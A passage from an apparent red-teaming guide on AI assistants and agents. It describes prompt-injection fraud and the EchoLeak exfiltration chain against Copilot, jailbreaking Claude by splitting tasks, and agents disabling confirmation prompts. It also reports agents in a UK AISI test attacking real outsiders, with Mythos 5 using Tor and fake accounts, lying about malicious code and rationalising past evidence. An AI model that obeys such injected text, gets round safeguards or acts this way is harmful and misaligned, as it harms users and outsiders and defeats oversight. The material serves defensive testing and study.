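Anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and practise attacks on it, whereas the fraud gang in the bank example would have to steal the bank's fraud-detection model or build a surrogate. The attacker's subscription lacks the victim's documents and settings, but it is otherwise much closer to the target than most surrogates are.

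The testers sent the email with its malicious part hidden from human readers. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot for the supplier's bank details. The search then retrieved the email, and the markers made the false details look like an extract from a real document in the model's input. The injection also included instructions for ignoring the model's other sources and writing the citation.

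The employee saw the attacker's account number with a reference to a familiar file. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) quotes Bargury as saying that the reference still pointed to valid information that the victim had created. The citation would have reassured an employee who only glanced at it, though opening the file and comparing the numbers would presumably have revealed the fraud.

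The attacker has to predict what an employee will ask the assistant. In Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), Bargury explains that a rough idea of the question is enough, and that Microsoft's suggested prompts, such as one for summarising email, make guessing easy. He also writes that the attacker needs no prior access to the company's systems or knowledge of them. That seems right, but a payment attack does require some knowledge of the business. The email has to name a supplier that the company pays and arrive before somebody looks up that supplier's payment details.

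The demonstration ended with Copilot's false answer. MITRE describes the financial loss as what would happen if the victim made the transfer. The exercise shows that an outsider could control what Copilot told an employee, but not how many employees would pay or whether a bank would stop the payment.

### Phishing that the employee never sees

In the worked bank simulation, the gang phished an employee in week 3 and attacked the fraud-detection model in week 8. Zenity's testers used a single email to deceive the company's AI assistant and, through it, an employee.

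This attack removes most of the protection that employees normally provide. A person who reads a phishing message may notice an odd sender or an unusual request. Here the employee starts the conversation and gets an answer from a tool the employer supplied. Employees don't report the malicious email because they haven't read it, so the security team loses the early warning that often lets it stop an ordinary phishing campaign.

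The bank's fraud-detection model also has fewer signs of fraud to detect, because the payment comes from a genuine customer, on the usual device, for an amount the customer owes. The main anomaly is the new account number. A bank that compares the supplier's name with the name on the receiving account might catch the fraud, unless the gang has opened an account under a similar name.

The company can protect itself by calling the supplier before it pays a new account, using a phone number from a signed contract or some other record that Copilot didn't retrieve. According to Zenity Labs, the attacker can control every character of Copilot's reply, and so could supply a false phone number with the false bank details.

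Bargury calls this kind of attack "remote Copilot execution", by analogy with remote code execution, in which an outsider runs a program on someone else's computer. The attack works only if an outsider can put text in front of the model, the model treats that text as instructions, and the assistant can do something harmful. The testers also got Copilot to leak data through its web searches and to send its user to a fake login page. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) reports that the fake page appeared within the Copilot chat.

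### What Microsoft fixed

Zenity Labs counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot and got past all of them. It says the Microsoft products that failed included Prompt Shields, which looks for instructions hidden in the text that a model retrieves. The attack still worked on 11 August 2024, and Microsoft was working with the testers on fixes. In a statement that MITRE reproduces, Microsoft said it was investigating and continuously improving its defences. MITRE's entry, last changed in November 2025, does not record a specific fix.

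Bargury thinks blocking the testers' exact wording would have achieved little. He estimates that finding a replacement would take a few minutes on average and a few hours at most. He runs a company that sells AI security and offers no measurements to support the estimate, but MITRE makes a similar point about a later exercise. In June 2025 Zenity's testers built a customer service agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making such agents, and modelled it on one at the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent read customers' emails, looked up their history and wrote to a suitable consultant. The testers emailed the agent and got it first to reveal its tools and then to send them private customer data. Microsoft quickly fixed the problem, and MITRE notes that the original prompts no longer work but others may.

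Microsoft could make a more definite repair to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research group Aim Labs reported in January 2025. An attacker could use it to steal data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past a series of safeguards:

- The instructions looked harmless enough to pass Microsoft's detector for prompt injections.
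- Copilot put the stolen data into a web address, using a form of link that its filter did not catch.
- An image made the browser contact that address automatically, so the user didn't have to click.
- The browser accepted the image because the request went through a Microsoft Teams address on its list of trusted sites.

Some of these techniques had been used before. In 2023 a researcher stole conversations from Google's chatbot Bard by putting the data in an image's address, and also sent it through a domain that the company trusted. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, points out that the same danger arises whenever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out.

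Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install.

Blocking the assistant from sending data to the attacker would not stop the payment attack, because the attack doesn't depend on it. The false answer only has to reach the employee's screen, and displaying answers there is the assistant's normal function.

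### A stolen mailbox with an assistant in it

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test from August 2026 that took the payment attack further, but started with one employee's stolen email account. The security company's testers got as far as a fraudulent wire transfer, though no real company lost money.

The testers used the employee's Copilot to find information and choose a target. They had it write a phishing message to the chief executive in the employee's style. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the link in the message led through a fake sign-in page that captured the executive's session, which got the testers past multifactor authentication. Copilot also helped write a mailbox rule that hid the security alerts.

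The testers asked Copilot about recent financial emails in the executive's mailbox, and it found a $247,500 payment awaiting final approval. In the last stage, according to IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test*, Copilot drafted a message asking the finance staff to change the destination account. The message came from the executive's real mailbox and referred to a real payment. Forwarding rules intercepted the confirmation.

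The testers didn't need a prompt injection for any of this. Copilot worked as designed for the signed-in user and had no way to detect that this user was an intruder. Bargury had shown similar uses in 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that several of his attacks required access to someone's email account, but that Copilot then made the attacker much faster.

How much time the assistant saves is hard to judge. Cyber Security News says it saves hours of manual searching, but an intruder who typed "wire transfer" into the mailbox's ordinary search box might have found the payment in minutes. A red team could measure the difference by asking two groups of testers to find the payment in the same mailbox, one group with the assistant and one without, and timing them.

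The three attacks call for different defences:

| Defence | Zenity's payment attack | EchoLeak | Barracuda's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for hidden instructions | Could stop it, though Microsoft's did not | Could stop it, though Microsoft's did not | No effect on ordinary requests |
| Blocking outside images and links | No effect on the false answer | Closes the way out | No effect on Copilot's part |
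| Phishing-resistant sign-in | No effect | No effect | Protects the executive's session |
| Ringing the supplier on a known number | Exposes the false account | No effect | Exposes the false account |

A bank that tested its staff with only one of these attacks could easily spend money on the wrong defense. The phone call looks like the best protection for payments because it works against both attacks on them, but it depends on an employee making the call every time, even when the chief executive seems to be in a hurry.

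### Tools and permissions decide the harm

In Zenity's payment attack, Copilot could only give a false answer, so the money was safe until a person acted on that answer. The customer service agent had an email tool and leaked the data by itself. In an October 2024 exercise by HiddenLayer, instructions hidden in a PDF made Anthropic's Claude, which was operating a computer, run a command to delete the user's files.

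An outsider can also use an internal employee's permissions through the AI. In June 2025, Cato Networks showed how this could happen at a company that uses AI to process support requests. The attacker submits a request, and the AI reads it while working with the employee's access. The attacker can then reach whatever the employee may read or change.

Suppose a company can choose between two assistants for its accounts department. The first obeys a hidden instruction in 40 per cent of attempts but can only display bank details, and one employee in ten would use the false details without checking. The second obeys in 5 per cent of attempts but can send the payment itself. The first leads to a fraudulent payment in 4 per cent of attempts and the second in 5 per cent, so the second is slightly more dangerous even though it obeys one-eighth as often.

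Companies can make an agent ask a person for confirmation before it does anything important. In a 2025 test, the coding tool Cursor asked its user before running the attacker's command, which MITRE says might have prevented the harm. This protection fails if an attacker can turn it off. Researchers did this in February 2026 to OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging apps. After the victim clicked a malicious link, the researchers stole an access token, switched off the confirmation request and ran commands on the victim's machine.

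In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, some without any login. Some of the agents' configuration files held keys to their owners' other services. O'Reilly also published a booby-trapped but harmless "skill", an add-on that gives the agent new instructions, and 16 people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped such cases to find the techniques that attackers depend on most. ATLAS lists O'Reilly's tests and the malicious link as exercises, although Sundar calls them incidents. None of them involved a theft from a bank.

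A red team should list an assistant's tools before it writes any injections. For each tool, the team needs to know whose permissions the assistant uses, whether a person must approve the action, and who can change that approval requirement. If the assistant can prepare payments but not release them, the test should include the person who releases them, since that person may approve whatever the assistant has prepared.

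### The same email can fail and then work

A conventional software flaw usually behaves the same way each time under the same conditions, but a language model often doesn't, because it generally chooses each word with some randomness. With Copilot, the outcome also depends on how the employee phrases the question and which other documents the search finds, so an injection that fails once may work a few minutes later.

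Testers therefore have to repeat each attack and report how often it succeeds. Neither Zenity Labs nor MITRE gives a success rate for the payment attack, so readers can't tell whether the email worked almost every time or only occasionally. O'Reilly's count of 16 victims isn't a rate either, because a rate would also require the number of people who downloaded the skill but for whom it didn't work.

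The report has to define an attempt, which for the payment attack could mean one email or one question to the assistant. MITRE classes the indexed email as a form of persistence because the injection can run each time a search retrieves the email. If the injection succeeded with only 5 per cent of questions, 30 independent questions would give the gang a 79 per cent chance of at least one success. That is the same chance it had when it phished 30 employees, but here it has sent only one email.

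Averages over many prompts can also mislead. Suppose testers write ten injections, run each 100 times, and succeed in 9 per cent of the 1,000 runs. Each injection might work about nine times in 100, or nine of them might never work and the tenth might work 90 times in 100. In the second case, a real attacker would send only the tenth, and the company's risk would be ten times the average. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes attackers similarly revising a prompt until it works consistently. Testers should report the rate for each prompt separately and run the best one again, since the highest of ten results is partly luck.

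A rate for the model alone still isn't the chance of losing money. For the payment attack, the chance that one question leads to a payment order is roughly:

*P* = *d* × *r* × *m* × *e*

Here *d* is the chance that the email gets past the filters and into the index, *r* the chance that the search retrieves it for the employee's question, *m* the chance that the model gives the false account number, and *e* the chance that the employee uses that number without checking. Each assumes that the attack has passed the earlier stages. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, their product *P* is 0.12. A test of the model alone would measure only *m*, which at 60 per cent is five times *P*.

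A company can also use the formula to decide where to spend money. A better model that halved *m* would reduce the risk to 6 per cent. A rule about ringing suppliers that cut *e* from 0.5 to 0.05 would reduce it to 1.2 per cent. If the company already had such a rule but few people followed it, the red team would find that out only by including employees in the test.

Testers can measure the first three values by running hundreds of questions on a copy of the system without involving employees. They can test the employees only a few times before people hear about the tests. They should use an invented supplier and a receiving account that the company controls, because false details for a real supplier could misdirect a real payment. Afterwards, they should delete the email and check that the assistant no longer finds it.

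The defenders may also have trouble reconstructing the attack. Bargury complained in 2024 that customers couldn't properly monitor Copilot without buying another Microsoft product. To reconstruct the payment attack, the blue team would need records of the employee's question, the passages the search retrieved and the model's answer. Without them, it might see only an unopened email and, weeks later, a complaint from an unpaid supplier. The control team should check before the test that the company keeps these records.

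### Results with a short life

A test of a hosted assistant can quickly go out of date, as the repair of EchoLeak shows. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything. That is convenient for security, but a supplier can change the model, the search or the filters in the same way after a red team has finished, so an attack that failed in March may work in April even if the customer has changed nothing.

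A useful report therefore includes the date, the model's version if the supplier discloses it, the filters in use, and the assistant's tools and permissions. As with the bank's test payments, the company can rerun the test emails after each update it learns about, and at regular intervals in case it misses one.

Retesting with only old emails can give false reassurance. Suppose an email worked in 60 of 100 runs before the supplier's repair and in none afterwards. The supplier may have fixed the underlying weakness or may only have added a way to detect that email. To find out which, the company could give a skilled tester a fixed period, perhaps two days, to write new ones. If the tester writes a working one within a few hours, the repair was narrow. The time taken is worth reporting alongside the success rate, and would also test Bargury's estimate of minutes or hours.

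A short run of failures proves little here, as with the ten blocked payments in the bank simulation. Even after 20 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be about 14 per cent, and a much lower rate would satisfy an attacker who can wait for 20 more questions.

### MITRE's scripted attacks

This repetition is tedious by hand, which is one reason to automate it. MITRE already had Caldera, a tool for automating conventional attacks. MITRE's *A Scalable, Automated Adversary Emulation Platform* describes it as software that can test a network's defences automatically or help a human red team, with plugins that add new techniques. In early 2023, MITRE released two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, which added some ATLAS techniques and profiles of attackers who target AI systems.

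In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter announced scripted prompt injections against a chatbot, which extend this to language models. The team wrote the supporting code as playbooks for Ansible, a program that sets up and operates computers by following written lists of steps. A tester could in principle use such a playbook to build a fresh chatbot, run the attack, record the result, clear everything away and start again.

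The scripts accept different models, so a bank could compare two models with everything else unchanged. But an injection refined on one model may fail on another only because it suits the first one better. A bank that ran the same script on both might therefore buy a model only because the injection had been refined on the other. It would do better to let testers adapt the injection to each model for the same number of hours and then compare the best results.

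A company that uses the playbooks is also likely to learn more about its model than about its business. A new chatbot comes without the company's files, its employees' permissions or the accounts clerk who is about to pay a supplier. The company would have to add these before the test could show whether a hidden instruction leads to a lost payment.

In May, MITRE was planning to publish the first code through the ATLAS pages on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and to connect it to Caldera with new plugins. By August 2026 it had published a related project, the ATLAS Agent, an assistant that answers questions about the catalogue and was only planned in May. ATT&CK's October 2026 release added techniques that target or use AI, so testers may now find AI-related steps in both catalogues.

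The attack scripts are harder to trace. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which worked on them, had published five newer blog posts by 4 December 2026, but none announced the scripts or the Caldera plugins. MITRE may have released them without a post.

On 9 November 2026 the US standards agency NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on machine-learning systems, with a focus on agents. It may give testers more consistent terms for their reports. The draft sorts attacks by several criteria, including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and is open for comment until 18 December.

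## AI agents in the attacker's role

MITRE's scripts repeat attacks that people have designed. An AI agent can choose the steps itself, run the commands, read the results and try something else. Both criminals and testers now use agents this way, which complicates the capability entry in a threat-actor profile. A small gang used to need years of training or a lot of money to gain a skill it lacked, but now it can get some skills by renting an agent by the hour.

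A threat profile of a fraud gang that uses AI should specify which model the gang could get, whether the developer's safeguards would block the work, which stages of the attack the gang would hand over to the model, and who would check the results. "Uses AI" alone is too vague to help the red team much. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos 5 model only to invited organisations, for defensive security work. A profile that gives the gang this model would need evidence that the gang could obtain an invited organisation's access.

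### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The attackers got around the model's restrictions by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude it was working for a security company on a legitimate test.

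Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results. The 80 to 90 per cent figure probably overstates Claude's share of the difficult work, because choosing a target takes few of the steps but matters a great deal. Anthropic published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check the account. Still, a red team that imitates such a group should include these errors, since an agent that never made them would be more capable than the real attacker.

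A language model can also play a much smaller part in an attack. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported the LAMEHUG malware (MITRE case AML.CS0044) in July 2025 and linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state group. Once on a victim's computer, LAMEHUG used a freely available model, hosted online, to write commands for gathering system information and copying documents. An ordinary program could have done the same with fixed commands. Leaving them out may help the malware avoid scanners that look for known commands, but the malware then has to contact the model, and defenders can notice or block that connection.

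### Pricing each stage of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a more systematic way to describe what AI adds to cyberattacks. They argue that the main danger is that AI makes stages of an attack that used to require a lot of time or expertise easier. They compare their method to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of a basket of groceries.

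In one study, researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack, including phishing and ransomware. They then used incident records and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up most. For each bottleneck, testers measure how much AI reduces the time needed, raises the success rate, lowers the skill required, or makes it easier to repeat the work against more targets.

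Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, on 50 hacking challenges. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of them. Its success rate was 40 per cent on avoiding detection, 30 per cent on writing malware, 11 per cent on gathering information, and 6 per cent on exploiting software flaws. They concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. Much stronger models have since surpassed these results, so a red team should reuse the method and measure again.

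A red team has to repeat each challenge before it can estimate what a success would cost an attacker, because the solve rate from a single run can have different explanations. If a model solves one challenge in 16 because it is unreliable, an attacker can try again, and at €5 per attempt a success costs about €80 on average. If the other 15 are beyond the model's ability, further attempts at them are useless.

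To turn such estimates into a budget, the team can multiply the old cost *c* of each stage by the fraction *a* that remains with AI, and add up the results:

*C* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>*c*<sub>n</sub>

The fraud gang in the worked simulation spent €4,000 on phishing and €8,000 on stolen logins and outside accounts, €12,000 in all. AI would do little to cut the €8,000. Suppose €3,000 of the phishing money paid for researching employees, writing messages and building the fake site, and the other €1,000 paid for servers and web addresses. If AI cut the €3,000 by 90 per cent, the phishing would cost €1,300 and the whole attack €9,300, a saving of less than a quarter.

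The gang could instead run three phishing campaigns for the old price of one. A single campaign had a 39 per cent chance of gaining access unnoticed. Three independent campaigns would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to about 78 per cent, and the bank's expected loss from €17,850 to about €25,500. The real increase would be smaller, because a bank that caught the first campaign would watch for the next. The profile should therefore leave the gang's budget at €12,000 and let the testers buy more with it. The profile also shows the bank that AI helps this gang least in acquiring accounts to receive the money.

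### An agent against ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten security professionals, six existing AI agents and their own agent, ARTEMIS, at finding weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. ARTEMIS can start several smaller agents at once and check their findings before reporting them.

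ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real weaknesses, and 82 per cent of its reports were valid. The existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the software around a model matters as well as the model. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional.

The ARTEMIS agent found a flaw in an old server that the professionals missed. Their browsers could not open the server's outdated page, but ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could ignore the problem. The agent had trouble with programs that have graphical interfaces, and it raised more false alarms than the professionals did.

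These results are better evidence of how well agents find weaknesses than of how well they play an attacker. The professionals had hours rather than the weeks of a normal engagement, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through activity they would usually have blocked. Nobody had to achieve a criminal gang's goal undetected, a task in which false alarms and clumsy probing would hurt an attacker most.

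### A test that reached people outside it

In July 2026, agents in a British government test targeted people who, unlike the university, had not agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking ability of seven models by asking each to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks.

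The institute ran the challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run in detail. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target got software from GitHub and picked a project there without properly checking that the target used it. The project belonged to a developer who had nothing to do with the test.

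The agent used the anonymity network Tor to get around GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the developer to ask for approval. An outsider examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back, while using fake accounts to make the change look safe. The developer never approved it, and the agent continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

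In other runs, Mythos 5 published a fake payment page to spread malware, tried to log in to a real developer's account, and planted instructions for AI tools that might review its code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. The runs were therefore not independent, so "10 out of 122" is a poor estimate of how likely a fresh agent is to do this.

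The institute's mistakes contributed. In some runs, the instructions barred agents from the network they needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 received such instructions ten times and tried the forbidden route in seven, according to XenoSpectrum. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### What the agent did with the evidence

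Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) announced an investigation into whether this was a reasonable mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet connection was genuine. They then let the agent continue, while another program simulated the results of its commands so that nothing could reach the internet. They also asked the agent whether the attack would hurt anyone.

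After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, and even the lowest rate in that range would be unacceptable in a test on a live bank.

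The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a person who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", although they acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from what the model wrote and that they know little about how Anthropic trained it.

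They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
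| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that stops when it can't create an email account may continue if someone gives it one. Red teams give their agents this kind of help.

Anthropic's newer models did much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while the institute can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Suspicion may have had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning invented results. It might have attacked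 less if it had believed the outsiders were real.

### Rules of engagement for an agent

A bank that uses an agent to simulate a fraud gang should first control the agent's network connection, because telling the agent it is isolated doesn't isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the company told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, and it got into real companies' systems. Anthropic's first search of its records, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes an internal research model that resorted to breaking into an outside company's platform to solve hard tasks.

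A tester can copy the necessary tools into the test environment beforehand and block all outside addresses except those on a short list. The bank simulation needs some outside contact because the gang has to phish employees and move money. The agent could draft the phishing messages and a person could send them to the 30 agreed employees. The one-payment limit on each test account already restricts how the agent can move money.

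The written scope also needs more detail for agents than for human testers. UK AISI hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people, and says it was previously unclear that models with safety training needed such instructions. A human tester would know without being told that a stranger's software project was off limits. An agent's scope should list the people, accounts and systems it may touch and forbid everything else. Somebody should also solve the task within those limits before the test begins, to check that the rules allow a solution. But the "DO NOT ATTACK" result suggests that even clear instructions can fail, so the network has to enforce the same limits.

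Supervision has to be much faster than in an ordinary test. In the European bank tests, testers report at least weekly, but an agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 60,000 actions in a week. The institute's general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. A monitor built for the test could have blocked the first attempt to open a GitHub account.

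Such a monitor shouldn't rely on the agent's explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the monitor Anthropic used to review transcripts would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Checking each action against the list of permitted targets avoids this problem.

The developer and the other GitHub users had no contract with the institute, no contact on a control team and no way to stop the test. A human red team can also harm outsiders, but its members can usually tell when they have reached one. If a scenario needs an attack through open-source software, the bank can host a private copy of the project and have someone from the control team play its maintainer. After each run, the team should remove any accounts and files the agent created, to protect outsiders and to stop the next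 agent from using them. The institute had to do this afterwards with GitHub's help, and also notified the users the agents had contacted.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of them around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

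### More realistic, or only faster?

One argument for AI-run simulations is that some real attackers now use agents, and a test run entirely by people would miss the speed and odd mistakes of such an attack. Agents also try tedious routes that people skip, as ARTEMIS did with the old server. Mythos 5's fake accounts and its response to being caught were unscripted, and they resembled a determined human attacker's behaviour more closely than a fixed sequence of commands would.

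The argument against giving an agent this role is that its choices come from its training and its task rather than a criminal's interests. Mythos 5 spent enormous effort on a project that had no verified connection to its target, while a gang with €12,000 would want some reason to expect money from it. A gang also fears arrest and has to save its stolen accounts for attempts that might work. Testers can write these limits into the agent's instructions, but after the July incident they have little reason to assume it will follow them. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the institute's safer alternative, in which another program simulates the whole environment. This protects outsiders but removes the real employees, defenders and bank systems that an adversarial simulation is supposed to test.

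How realistic an agent is therefore depends on the attacker profile. An agent can realistically simulate a group known to use one, provided the testers give it a model and a level of human supervision the group could plausibly have. For a gang that works by hand, an agent is mainly an easy way to try many more attack paths, and people should choose which of those paths the gang would follow. The bank could check how much using an agent changes the results by giving a human team and a supervised agent the same profile and budget on a copy of its systems, then comparing the routes they took and the alerts they set off.
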